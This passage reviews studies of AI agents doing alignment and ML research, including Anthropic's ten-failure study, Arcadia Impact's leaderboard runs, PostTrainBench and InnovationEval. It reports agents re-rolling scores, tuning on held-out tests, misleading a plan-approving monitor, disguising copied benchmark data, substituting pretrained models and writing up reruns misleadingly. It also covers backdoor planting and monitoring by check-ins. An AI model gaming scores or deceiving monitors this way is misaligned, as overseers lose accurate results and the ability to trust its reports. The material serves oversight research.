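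Moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top also added little safety. A deception method from the middle scored 5.4 in Petri, about the same as the winner. For prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. At the bottom, one deception method had a slightly positive leaderboard score but made Gemma worse, with a Petri score of 8.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may provide no further useful signal beyond a certain point, or that such small models can't become much safer. They audited only four methods for each of two failures, so they can't tell which explanation is right. Still, contest organisers should hesitate to treat small differences near the top of such a leaderboard as differences in safety.

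### What the agents tried

The agents mostly refined published methods. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their attempts trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one reply over another.

Chen and colleagues restricted the agents working on sycophancy to see what mattered most. When the agents could only train the model to imitate examples, they closed 6.0 percent of the gap with unaltered public data and 4.5 percent with examples they could build however they liked. The 4.5 percent rose to 18.7 percent when they could also add a training term that pulls the model's predictions towards those of a frozen copy of itself. With no restrictions, the agents reached 26.4 percent. Many of the unrestricted methods altered the copy's activations to make it less sycophantic before training the model to match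 it. The training objective therefore seems to have mattered much more than the data, though this evidence comes from one failure in one model.

### Ten failures at once

A method that fixes one failure may make another worse. To test for this, the researchers had 12 agents spend a week on GLM-4-32B and another 12 on Qwen2.5-72B, both much larger models. Petri rated every entry on ten kinds of misbehaviour, a list slightly different from the main study's.

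The researchers took the geometric mean of only the ratings that improved, then multiplied it by the share of ratings that improved. An entry that closed 0.4 of the gap on each of five ratings and did nothing for the other five would get 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. A plain geometric mean over all ten would too easily give zero to an otherwise good entry, since one rating with no improvement would be enough.

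The average Petri rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one. Fixing one failure rarely made another much worse. The main conflict was with helpfulness, because a model can easily look safe by refusing more requests. The evaluator rejected 73 entries for the smaller model, 69 of them at least partly because the model refused too many harmless requests. The best of these scored 48.02 out of 100, while the best entry that passed every check scored 21.61.

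Both winners only just passed the refusal check, and both refused slightly more than the untrained models. Similarly, several of the IFEval drops in the main study were just too small for the check to catch. When agents search for the highest score that still passes a check, they are likely to end up with results that barely pass it.

### Thirty human ideas

Chen and colleagues recruited the 28 researchers through Surge AI, a company that supplies expert work for AI training. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. They could use AI assistants to search for papers and write up proposals, but the ideas had to be their own. A second expert reviewed every proposal. Chen and colleagues then implemented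 the accepted ideas and trained each one with three random seeds.

The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so, and 9.7 hours on deception. Running five agents for 9.7 hours at about $4 an hour each would cost $194 in model use, excluding chips. A single human proposal could cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

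On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The scoring rule probably explains part of this. A decent idea scores zero unless it improves every benchmark. Agents could see which benchmark hadn't improved and try again, but the human researchers had no chance to do so.

Being able to revise would probably have helped the human researchers on deception in particular. Both the best human proposal and the agents' winning method centered on training Gemma on its own honest answers so that pressure wouldn't change them. The human proposal described the learning rate and other settings as starting values to tune, but nobody was going to tune them.

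The size of the agents' lead on deception depends heavily on the comparison:

| Agent result | Human result | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the best methods from several runs, 85% | Average of all six ideas, 20% | 65 points |
| Best method in the main run, 82% | Best idea that passed the capability check, 51% | 31 points |
| Best method in the main run, 82% | Best idea that failed the check, 68% | 14 points |

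Anthropic's chart shows the widest of these gaps, between the agents' winners and typical human entries. In the text, however, Anthropic says that Claude's best method was 20 percent better than the best human proposal. That figure matches 82 against 68, so the "best human proposal" seems to be the idea that failed the capability check. The comparison of 82 with 51 is the fairest of the three, but it still compares the best of 163 attempts with the best of six. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of so many noisy scores overstates the agents' performance.

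They also say that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and stronger incentives. They present the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods. The result does support that division, but it is much weaker evidence on whether an agent's typical idea is better than a researcher's.

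The agents' ideas were also not clearly more original than the human ones. AI judges with web search rated the winning sycophancy method 39 out of 100 for novelty, and the human ideas 36. For power seeking, the ratings were 42 and 41. When a judge rejected unsurprising proposals, the winners' ratings rose to 64 and 66. In Petri audits, the more novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

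### Starting from a human idea

Agents did about as well when they started from one of the human proposals as when they chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs of each kind to test whether a strong human idea would give agents a head start, as it might if they are good at refining methods. In the new runs, which began with a human proposal, the agents had to implement it faithfully and give it a fair try before changing or abandoning it.

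Giving each agent on a team a different human idea didn't help either. In seven such runs on jailbreaks, the teams explored more widely at first, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts as they settled on the same type of method. Teams with no human proposal finished slightly ahead, but within the margin of error.

The experiment shows only that one more idea, from someone who had spent a day on it, added nothing measurable. The agents may still have needed human ideas, since every run began with a survey of published research, most of it presumably by people, which also makes credit harder to assign.

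### Cheating

After the runs, Claude models read the transcripts of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning, and looked for cheating. They confirmed it in 39, or 2.4 percent.

Most of these attempts (26) were score re-rolling, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents built training data that copied a benchmark's format. In eight, they tried to mislead the monitor that approved their plans. One agent noticed that its prompts planted a wrong belief exactly as a sycophancy benchmark does, and planned to vary the wording so it could defend this as a general pattern. The counts add up to 44 because some attempts fall into more than one category.

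Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well. None became a reported method.

The geometric mean may make re-rolling more tempting, because it magnifies the effect of luck on the weakest benchmark. In the earlier example with scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, a lucky run that raised the lowest score to 0.17 would raise the mean from 0.34 to 0.41.

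Copying a benchmark's format is also hard to separate from legitimate work. The briefing told agents which benchmark scores they were trying to improve. The winning deception method trained Gemma on questions, continuations and false premises, which correspond fairly closely to the three parts of MASK. The best human proposal also covered three kinds of pressure with the three benchmarks in mind. Both followed the rules, but part of their success on MASK may come from their fit with the benchmark, which could help explain the weaker Petri result.

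The true cheating rate may be higher than 2.4 percent. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention misbehaviour in its reasoning. It warns that future models may not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

In the main study, a strong model improved much weaker ones. An AI company would eventually want the reverse, with current models helping to align their more capable successors. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) of Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had been through some initial safety training but not most of what Anthropic gives its released models. The two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability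 from the research group Epoch AI.

Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures together and could change only the training data. Petri scored each solution, and the system rejected any that significantly worsened one of the failures, made the model refuse more harmless requests or made it more likely to notice that it was being tested. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. It closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8.

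This is an impressive result for so little data, especially as the sycophancy experiment suggested that changing the data was less effective. But Sonnet 5 was tuning its work to the Petri score, so the 65 percent is a leaderboard score, and there was no separate final test. The main study's results show how far such a score can exceed the score on a new test. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvement would survive the further reinforcement learning that models normally go through before release.

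Anthropic says the winning solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production alignment procedure. If this refers to the number of training examples, the production procedure would have used about 36 million. Chen and colleagues compare the solution only with published training recipes for open models, which used about 300,000 and 1.4 million preference comparisons. The number of examples is a poor measure of efficiency in both comparisons, because ordinary safety training must address much more than these ten failures.

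### Two versions of the claims

The study appeared both on Anthropic's alignment blog and as a preprint. The blog post's title says that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The preprint's title drops that word and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, though its text still says that agents reliably improve their scores.

The preprint's abstract also says that the human researchers developed "one-shot" methods, a limit that the blog version mentions only later. The blog version says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works, while the preprint says that this is decided by benchmarks or evaluations set in advance. The change is justified because people chose the benchmarks, and AI judges score some of them.

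The blog's conclusion says that the methods preserved general capabilities, while the preprint says they "largely" did. Anthropic's summary goes further than both, saying that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities". That claim is hard to reconcile with the drop in IFEval scores for all ten methods, which the blog and the preprint each report in an appendix.

All the failures in the study were "well-characterized", with several public benchmarks and years of research behind each. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, rare or too minor in weaker models for anyone to have measured them. Before agents could work on those, somebody would have to build a test to score the agents' work.

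## Arcadia Impact's agents on a shared leaderboard

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an organisation in London, gives research problems to small fleets of Claude agents and ranks their results on a leaderboard that all the agents can read. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes three of these runs. The agents did their best work when the score stopped distinguishing between their entries, and their worst when a judge gave the same text a different score each time. The researchers also questioned agents partway through the runs and found gaming that the person in charge had missed.

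Draganov and Robertson's *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* describes the new team as eight people who work closely with the UK AI Security Institute, which also funds them.

### How a run works

Four to six agents receive a task and a description of how a program will score their work, then work for about 16 hours. They submit each finding, a hypothesis with a result, as a pull request (a proposed change to a shared code repository). The agents have a public metric to guide them, while a scorer tests every submission on a held-out metric and posts the result to the leaderboard. Agents can read each other's submissions and the comments on them.

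The held-out test is only partly hidden, as in the weak-to-strong study. One agent's account of the rules suggests that its best score determined its final rank, which rewards a lucky result as much as a good method.

A run produces a couple of hundred submissions, roughly one every five minutes. The researchers tried judging runs by the final score, by surveying the people involved and by analysing transcripts in detail, but they now find check-ins most useful. In a check-in, they branch an agent's conversation partway through the run and question the copy, so the original continues without seeing the questions. They can also do this after a run has ended.

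One question asks for the agent's current goal in its own words. Another asks whether it would behave differently with no other workers, no leaderboard and no single winner. A judge model then compares the agent's stated goal and behaviour with what the researchers wanted, and scores the agent from 0 for pursuing only the metric to 100 for pursuing the intended result.

### A rising score

In the first run, the agents had to teach a model invented bundles of properties, such as red, dog and triangle, without making the model less coherent. A model that has learned this bundle should supply "triangle" when given only "red" and "dog". The score was the model's accuracy on held-out cases, provided its coherence stayed above a minimum.

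The researcher in charge knew the task well and reported that every agent had stayed focused and submitted valuable work. The best score so far had also risen in steady steps, but that is weaker evidence than it looks because it can never fall.

When some agents' check-in scores dropped, the researchers looked at what those agents had been doing. One had abandoned its own experiment to copy a rival. Another had dismissed the public metric as uninformative and was tuning directly on the held-out score. A third had decided that the held-out scores of its best entries differed mainly by chance, and made more than ten near-duplicate submissions in a row to benefit from the noise. In its check-in, it said it would stop this "much earlier" without the competition.

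Copying a rival is the least worrying of these behaviors, since agents share their code partly so that others can use it. Too much copying, though, narrows the range of approaches they try. Tuning on the held-out score does more damage because it leaves the researchers without an independent test.

The researchers don't think the gaming lowered the run's overall quality, but they still consider it important because subtle cheating is the kind people most need to catch. They suspect that someone who already has a view of how a run went will ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find. The study of ten alignment failures reduced this risk by having models look for cheating in every transcript.

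### A score with no room to rise

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Safety researchers plant backdoors to test methods for finding or removing them. In the second run, the agents had to plant one that would survive random fine-tuning without harming the model's general abilities. They submitted trained models, and the scorer put each through the same fine-tuning before testing the backdoor and the model's abilities.

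The agents' entries immediately scored about as high as this metric allowed, which the researchers had not intended. In response, the agents built their own, stronger fine-tuning attacks and used them to improve their methods. They eventually found a way to plant backdoors that random fine-tuning does not remove. The researchers judged the result correct and useful, and call this run by far the most successful of the three.

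Their explanation is that the agents couldn't raise the score and so were free to pursue the purpose of the task. This is plausible, but the agents were still hill-climbing, only on metrics they had built themselves, which didn't improve their rank. The task probably helped too. There are obvious ways to make a fine-tuning attack stronger, and anyone can check whether a backdoor still works afterwards, whereas there is no comparable test for a persuasive essay.

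### The same essay, over and over

The third task was to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude has "parasitised" the AI safety community. The claim was that researchers adopt Claude's opinions about AI safety by talking to it. Language models judged the drafts on several criteria. The researchers who ran the task had low expectations for this run.

The researchers hoped that the agents would keep adding evidence, but after about 150 submissions the post had barely changed except in wording and sentence order. The agents had quickly worked out how the judges scored and noticed how noisy the scores were. One recorded that a judge that used debate had given the same content both 5.75 and 3.0. All the agents ended up resubmitting the same text in the hope of a new high score, and one responded to a poor result with "the lottery giveth and taketh". An identical entry could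 score higher by luck, which would not happen on a fixed test set.

The researchers tried three times to change this:

- They commented on pull requests, asking the agents to try new things. The agents made slightly larger changes to the phrasing, saw no improvement and went back to re-rolling.
- They changed the weights in the score. The agents worked out that half of it now came from a model debating the post, ran debates on models they hosted themselves, and concluded that these scores were noisy too.
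- They supplied a draft that the human researcher had written separately, hoping the agents would build on it. The agents submitted it, saw that it scored poorly and dropped it.

The researchers attribute this to a conflict between their original instruction to maximise the score, which the agents prioritised, and their later requests for good science. None of the changes removed the incentive to re-roll, since an agent could still resubmit the same text and benefit from a lucky score. The agents may also have given little weight to requests that appeared in pull request comments, where they were used to reading about each other's work.

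### The agent that started afresh

The researchers later repeated the essay run without intervening, and the person in charge dismissed the repeat as worthless. Check-ins did find some real work, though. After restarting without its earlier conversation, one agent decided to stop resubmitting rivals' entries and collected data to analyse from the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately went back to trying to raise its score.

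The fresh context may have helped because the agent no longer had a long record of its own re-rolling to continue. Vaid (2026) tested a similar change in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, giving coding agents problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule against cheating. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent when the first agent had seen no teammates' work.

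The agent's return to score-chasing suggests that its position on the leaderboard also mattered. It had done the research while in first place, when it had less to gain from another lucky score. But this is a single episode, and by then the agent had also had time to read more of its rivals' submissions. Arcadia's fleets contained only Claude models, and other models might react differently. *neuralFOMO* (2025) tested eight models with a points game and psychological questionnaires, and found that Llama-4-Maverick often chose strategies that hurt its rivals while Mistral-Small-3.2-24B consistently cooperated.

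### How far to trust a check-in

The Arcadia researchers warn against relying too heavily on check-ins, since an agent can lie in them. But they were surprised by how well the method worked, and their agents were often frank about gaming the score.

Asking directly can also bias the agent's answer. The second check-in question mentions rivals, a leaderboard and a single winner, so an agent could easily infer that the researcher suspects the competition is distorting its work, and it may then give the answer it thinks the researcher expects. Branching the conversation doesn't remove this bias, because it only keeps the question from affecting the run.

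Models' answers can depend heavily on such cues. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) gave seven models a questionnaire about choosing between a small sum now and a larger one later. Telling a model it was under pressure raised its measured impatience 2.8-fold in a new conversation, but 12.6-fold when the same words followed an earlier set of answers.

Models' statements about shortcuts also predicted their behavior poorly. GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in written dilemmas, but it cheated in 86 percent of coding episodes in which a test contradicted the specification. This is mainly a reason to doubt answers to the check-in question about a world without competition, because that question is also hypothetical, whereas an agent describing its current goal can refer to its recent work.

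Even asking a model about its recent work gives mixed results. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten when asked whether a plan to cheat followed the user's intention. On some other tasks where it had cheated, it reliably answered that its actions were in line with what users wanted.

Training might make such reports more dependable. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. The reward for the report depended only on honesty, and admitting a fault did not lower the reward for the original answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction without confessing 4.4 percent of the time on average, mostly because it was confused about the instructions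 or hadn't noticed its mistake. Arcadia's question about goals could reveal re-rolling that a confession might miss, since an agent told to maximise its score may not see re-rolling as breaking an instruction.

Asking agents to reflect on their work doesn't necessarily improve it. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, had agents judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it. The agents reward hacked in 56.3 percent of runs with this step and 55.6 percent without it.

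Arcadia's researchers found misbehaviour by looking at where check-in scores fell, so they could have missed an agent that gamed the metric while describing its goals well. As an independent check, they could easily use a program to find identical submissions or long runs of near-duplicates, then see whether check-in scores fell at the same points. They don't report doing this.

### What happened again

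The researchers repeated the backdoor run with one fewer agent and everything else unchanged. The new fleet also decided the metric was saturated, built stronger attacks and tried equivalent strategies.

The repeat of the essay run changed much more of the setup. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Claude Fable 5, for 16 hours instead of six, and there were a different number of agents. They still converged on re-rolling. One described resubmitting an identical text as "a free shot at widening my lead".

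The two essay fleets even chose the same main evidence, though nobody had suggested it to them. Both examined Inspect, a framework for testing AI models, and found that one of its test suites had a Claude model written into the code. Both then calculated what share of Inspect's code changes Claude had written. This evidence only weakly supports the essay's claim, because using Claude to write code doesn't show that researchers have adopted its opinions about AI safety.

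This consistency makes failures easier to study, since a researcher can change one rule and see whether the outcome changes. It also makes agreement between two fleets weaker evidence that a finding is true, because agents built on similar models may make the same mistake. Although the same task tended to produce the same behaviour, the researchers found it difficult to predict which new tasks would go smoothly.

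### Reports that people struggle to read

The agents' writing became harder to follow as runs went on. The title of one late submission in the backdoor run included the phrase "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution". This seems to describe an experiment that tests all four combinations of including or omitting two ingredients, "keying" and "meta". This submission supplied the combination with "meta" alone. The design is sensible, but a person would have to search earlier submissions to learn what the two ingredients were.

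The Arcadia researchers think that agents become so absorbed in their work that they start to express themselves unnaturally. Shared shorthand may also be useful to the agents. An agent that has read the previous hundred submissions may not need "keying" explained. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) discusses how compressed messages and private conventions in such systems make coordination more efficient but harder for people to understand.

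Unclear writing makes a large number of submissions harder to review. At five minutes each, 200 submissions would take a person nearly 17 hours to read, longer than the run itself. Another model could summarise them, but the summary may reflect what the researcher asked it to look for. Bowkis and colleagues warn that automated alignment research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. The first Arcadia run was a mild example of how this might start. The score rose and a well-informed person gave a favourable report, but neither the score nor the report revealed the gaming.

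### Whether competition was to blame

The Arcadia runs don't show how much of the gaming came from competition, because the researchers ran no comparison without a leaderboard. One agent predicted that it would behave better without rivals, but its prediction can't replace that comparison. It blamed the rule that its best score would count, and an agent working alone under that rule would also have a reason to re-roll.

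Agents can game a score even without rivals. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) had 13 coding agents work separately on 34 machine learning tasks while a simulated user kept asking for a higher score. The agents' files included the answers to the public test. In 403 of 1,326 runs, agents exploited the test, mostly by copying those answers or training on them. When the user applied more pressure, the first exploit came earlier, on average at round 4 instead of about round 20. In a separate comparison, an explicit ban in the prompt reduced the rate of exploitation from 100 to 8.3 percent, so clear instructions at the start may work better than Arcadia's requests during the run.

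Letting agents read each other's work may matter more than ranking them. In Vaid's team experiments, 94 percent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Many agents copied a cheat even when the record showed that it had been rejected. When the team chat contained a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had not yet been accepted, compared with 82 percent if the record marked it as accepted. Arcadia's researchers stepped in only after re-rolling had become common.

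The comparison is limited because most of Vaid's agents ran on an OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted. Vaid's agents also had an explicit rule against cheating, while Arcadia's were told to maximise a score.

Competition can still make behaviour worse, particularly on tasks like the essay. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary debates between models with debates that only one model could win, and scored behaviour such as boasting, inflammatory language and attacks on opponents. With four models, the score rose from 0.07 to 0.19 on factual questions and from 0.27 to 1.18 on persuasive essays. The essays also became less factual. A fair judge that gave feedback on the task reduced the essay score to 0.71. However, the models in the competitive debates were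 also told that losers would be removed from the platform, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of having one winner.

Arcadia's researchers acknowledge another problem with their essay task, in which they told the agents to argue only for a conclusion chosen in advance. The agents may have inferred that misrepresenting the evidence was acceptable, and the repeat can't rule this out because it used the same task. The researchers plan to study the effect of prescribing a conclusion, but their published plans don't include a run without a leaderboard. Since their repeated runs were so similar, even a few runs with private scores could be informative.

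## Machine learning research with and without a clear score

Arcadia's agents did well on backdoors, where anyone can check whether a backdoor survives an attack, and badly on an essay scored by a noisy judge. Tests of agents on machine learning research outside alignment show a similar pattern. Agents have quickly improved at raising a fixed score, but they have done poorly when they needed a new idea or when experts judged the result. This matters for alignment because, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, much of the work of deciding whether a model is safe has no reliable score.

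### From Kaggle medals to training models

MLE-bench, a 2024 benchmark, enters agents in 75 Kaggle contests and compares their scores with the human leaderboards. In 2025, agents with advanced scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working) reached medal level in up to 47 percent of the contests, as Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) note in *PostTrainBench*. Some of this success may come from memorized solutions, since people often publish theirs after a contest closes.

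PostTrainBench is closer to the work of an AI company. An agent gets a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The agent then has ten hours on one H100 chip to train the model for a particular benchmark. It can use the internet but is given no starter code or training data. There are four base models, the largest with about 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks covering maths, science, programming, tool use, writing and health advice. The agent may not train on the test questions, change the evaluation code or submit a different model.

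In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma 3 4B to write Python functions. It built a filter to keep the benchmark's problems out of its training data, then started training on about 203,000 examples. The job timed out after nearly six hours, with 38 percent complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and got a model that solved 28.7 percent of the problems. It trained once more on 30,000 examples, and the final model solved 37.3 percent, up from zero.

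In the results published in March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 23.2 percent. The untrained models scored 7.5 percent, and the chat versions released by their developers scored 51.1. The scorer gives a benchmark less weight if the gap between the untrained models and the developers' versions is large, so that closing half of the gap counts equally on every benchmark. The overall scores therefore convert into an average share of the gap closed, much like PGR:

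(23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) = 0.36.

By the same measure, Opus 4.6 closed 89 percent of the gap on tool use but only 12 percent on competition maths. Some of the improvement probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. With a few worked examples in their prompts, the base models scored 18.1 percent without any training.

Agents sometimes beat a model's developers on a single benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma to score 89 percent on tool use, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version. But Google had to build a model that was good at many things, while the agent trained Gemma only for this test.

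Scores have risen quickly. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, reports separate results for Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma 3 4B. On Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.6 Sol raised the overall score from 4.5 to 36.5 percent, about four fifths of the way to the official version's 44.8. The version Sol trained was better than the official one at tool use (93.5 against 84.0) but far worse at creative writing (13.6 against 49.2). These figures aren't directly comparable with the March averages, which cover all four models, but the improvement is too large for the difference in coverage to explain much of it.

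Better scaffolding has also helped. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raised PostTrainBench scores by adding structure to the agent's work. One keeps a tree of different ways to build the training data, and another divides the work into explicit stages for planning, data preparation, training and evaluation. Wen and colleagues, however, found that a fixed sequence of stages made their weak-to-strong agents perform worse. The tasks may explain the difference, since training a model for a known benchmark follows a familiar routine, whereas the weak-to-strong agents had to find out which ideas were worth a full experiment.

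The agents in PostTrainBench rarely tried unusual methods. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, and spent their effort on the data and settings. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* makes a related distinction between shallow and deep improvements. In one shallow improvement, an AI system made a piece of GPU code used in AlphaFold, a protein-structure model, over 15 percent faster than the best human versions. The expert engineers who had set the task said its strategy resembled the best human ones "but executed better". The deep improvements include Muon, a training algorithm from original human research that cut the time needed to train a small language model by 21 percent. A leaderboard records both kinds of improvement as a faster time, so its scores alone don't show whether agents are having new ideas.

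### Cheating on PostTrainBench

In early versions of PostTrainBench, which had simpler prompts, one agent edited the evaluation code to raise its score, and another downloaded a finished chat model instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues then clarified the rules and had a language model inspect each run's code. If it finds cheating, the run gets the untrained model's score.

Agents still cheated. In an extended set of runs, the judge raised 23 flags against five agents, 12 of them in Opus 4.6's 84 runs. In one case, Opus 4.6 copied benchmark problems into its training data and added "_custom" to the function names, apparently to hide where they came from. In other cases, it looked up which test questions its model had failed and generated training examples targeting them. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training after repeated failures and submitted Qwen's official chat model instead,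 explaining this in a code comment.

Other violations may have been mistakes. The tool-use benchmark is available online in a file labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on it. The same agent broke a rule against using OpenAI's API to generate training data. It had correctly noted this rule two and a half hours into the run, but it used the API for this purpose after about seven hours and several failed models, probably because the rule had dropped out of its context.

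The evidence for a link between capability and cheating is thin. Rank and colleagues see a worrying link because Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, with 21.6 percent, and had no flags. The cheating that the judge caught also can't have put Opus 4.6 in first place, since a flagged run gets the untrained model's score.

Opus 4.6 was flagged in about 14 percent of runs, much higher than the 2.4 percent of attempts in which Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating by a later Claude model on the ten alignment failures. The figures aren't equivalent because the two studies used different definitions. The safeguards also differed. Chen and colleagues had a monitor approve the code before training began, whereas in PostTrainBench agents could find the test questions online and the judge penalised them only afterwards.

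Newer models game scored tasks too. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested three models on training an image classifier to 94 percent accuracy as quickly as possible. Claude Fable 5 achieved the best result but also gamed the specification.

### Inventing a method that people had already found

Agents can do well on PostTrainBench with standard methods, but InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI, requires them to invent a new one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which human researchers had recently published. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

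GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours, 300 times the allowance for a PostTrainBench run, and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, implement and test them, and decide what to try next.

On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

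When they got stuck, both agents reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail as if they were new, even though the methods had little effect and the agents' reasoning showed that they had drawn on existing work. Few of the statements were directly false, so a lie detector that checks claims one by one would probably have missed the problem.

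Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO, though it didn't credit the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short in a separate test, even though Epoch gave it the paper. Even when they had the right idea, the agents had trouble making it work and persisting after early failures.

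Like the weak-to-strong task, this task had a clear score, so the lack of one can't explain the poor results. The choice of human comparison explains some of the contrast. Wen and colleagues compared their agents with two people who spent a week tuning older methods. Epoch compared its agents with a method chosen because it had recently succeeded, and many other human attempts to improve on the same baseline may have failed. The same agent could look far ahead of people in the first comparison and far behind in the second. Results on a single technique also can't show how often agents would succeed on others.

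### Two research questions and no score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used no automatic score. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, then had researchers who wrote those papers review its work. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built for.

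Each agent had $3,000 for model use, separate GPU credits and six days, including a one-day extension. It could use the web, delegate work to subagents and send its drafts to several AI reviewing tools. The goal was a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

Both reviewers rejected the results. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the paper on tables scored 1. The reviewer of the personas paper called its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could.

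The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software fault. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this before the runs, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own early ideas.

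The agents then gave up on those hypotheses too soon. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents tested ideas on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked, dropped the ambitious ideas when these tests failed, and treated the failures as findings.

The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of review, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of going back to look for a better approach, though they could have started a subagent with no memory of the failed work. They also ignored instructions they had acknowledged earlier, and both papers were over the page limit.

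Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different scaffolding. Sol improved on the earlier run by finding a dataset with real changes in it, but it ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution.

The agents did not misrepresent their results. They abandoned attractive claims that failed a test, and they caught five cases of subagents inventing or misreporting something. Epoch's agents, by contrast, had a score that they could raise by luck. But open-ended work doesn't generally prevent gaming. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found unprompted reward hacking in 30.5 percent of runs on open-ended research tasks, compared with 2.9 percent on narrow ones.

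Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't just report failure, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Still, the AI reviewers criticised many of the same things as the human reviewers, so bias is unlikely to explain the rejections.

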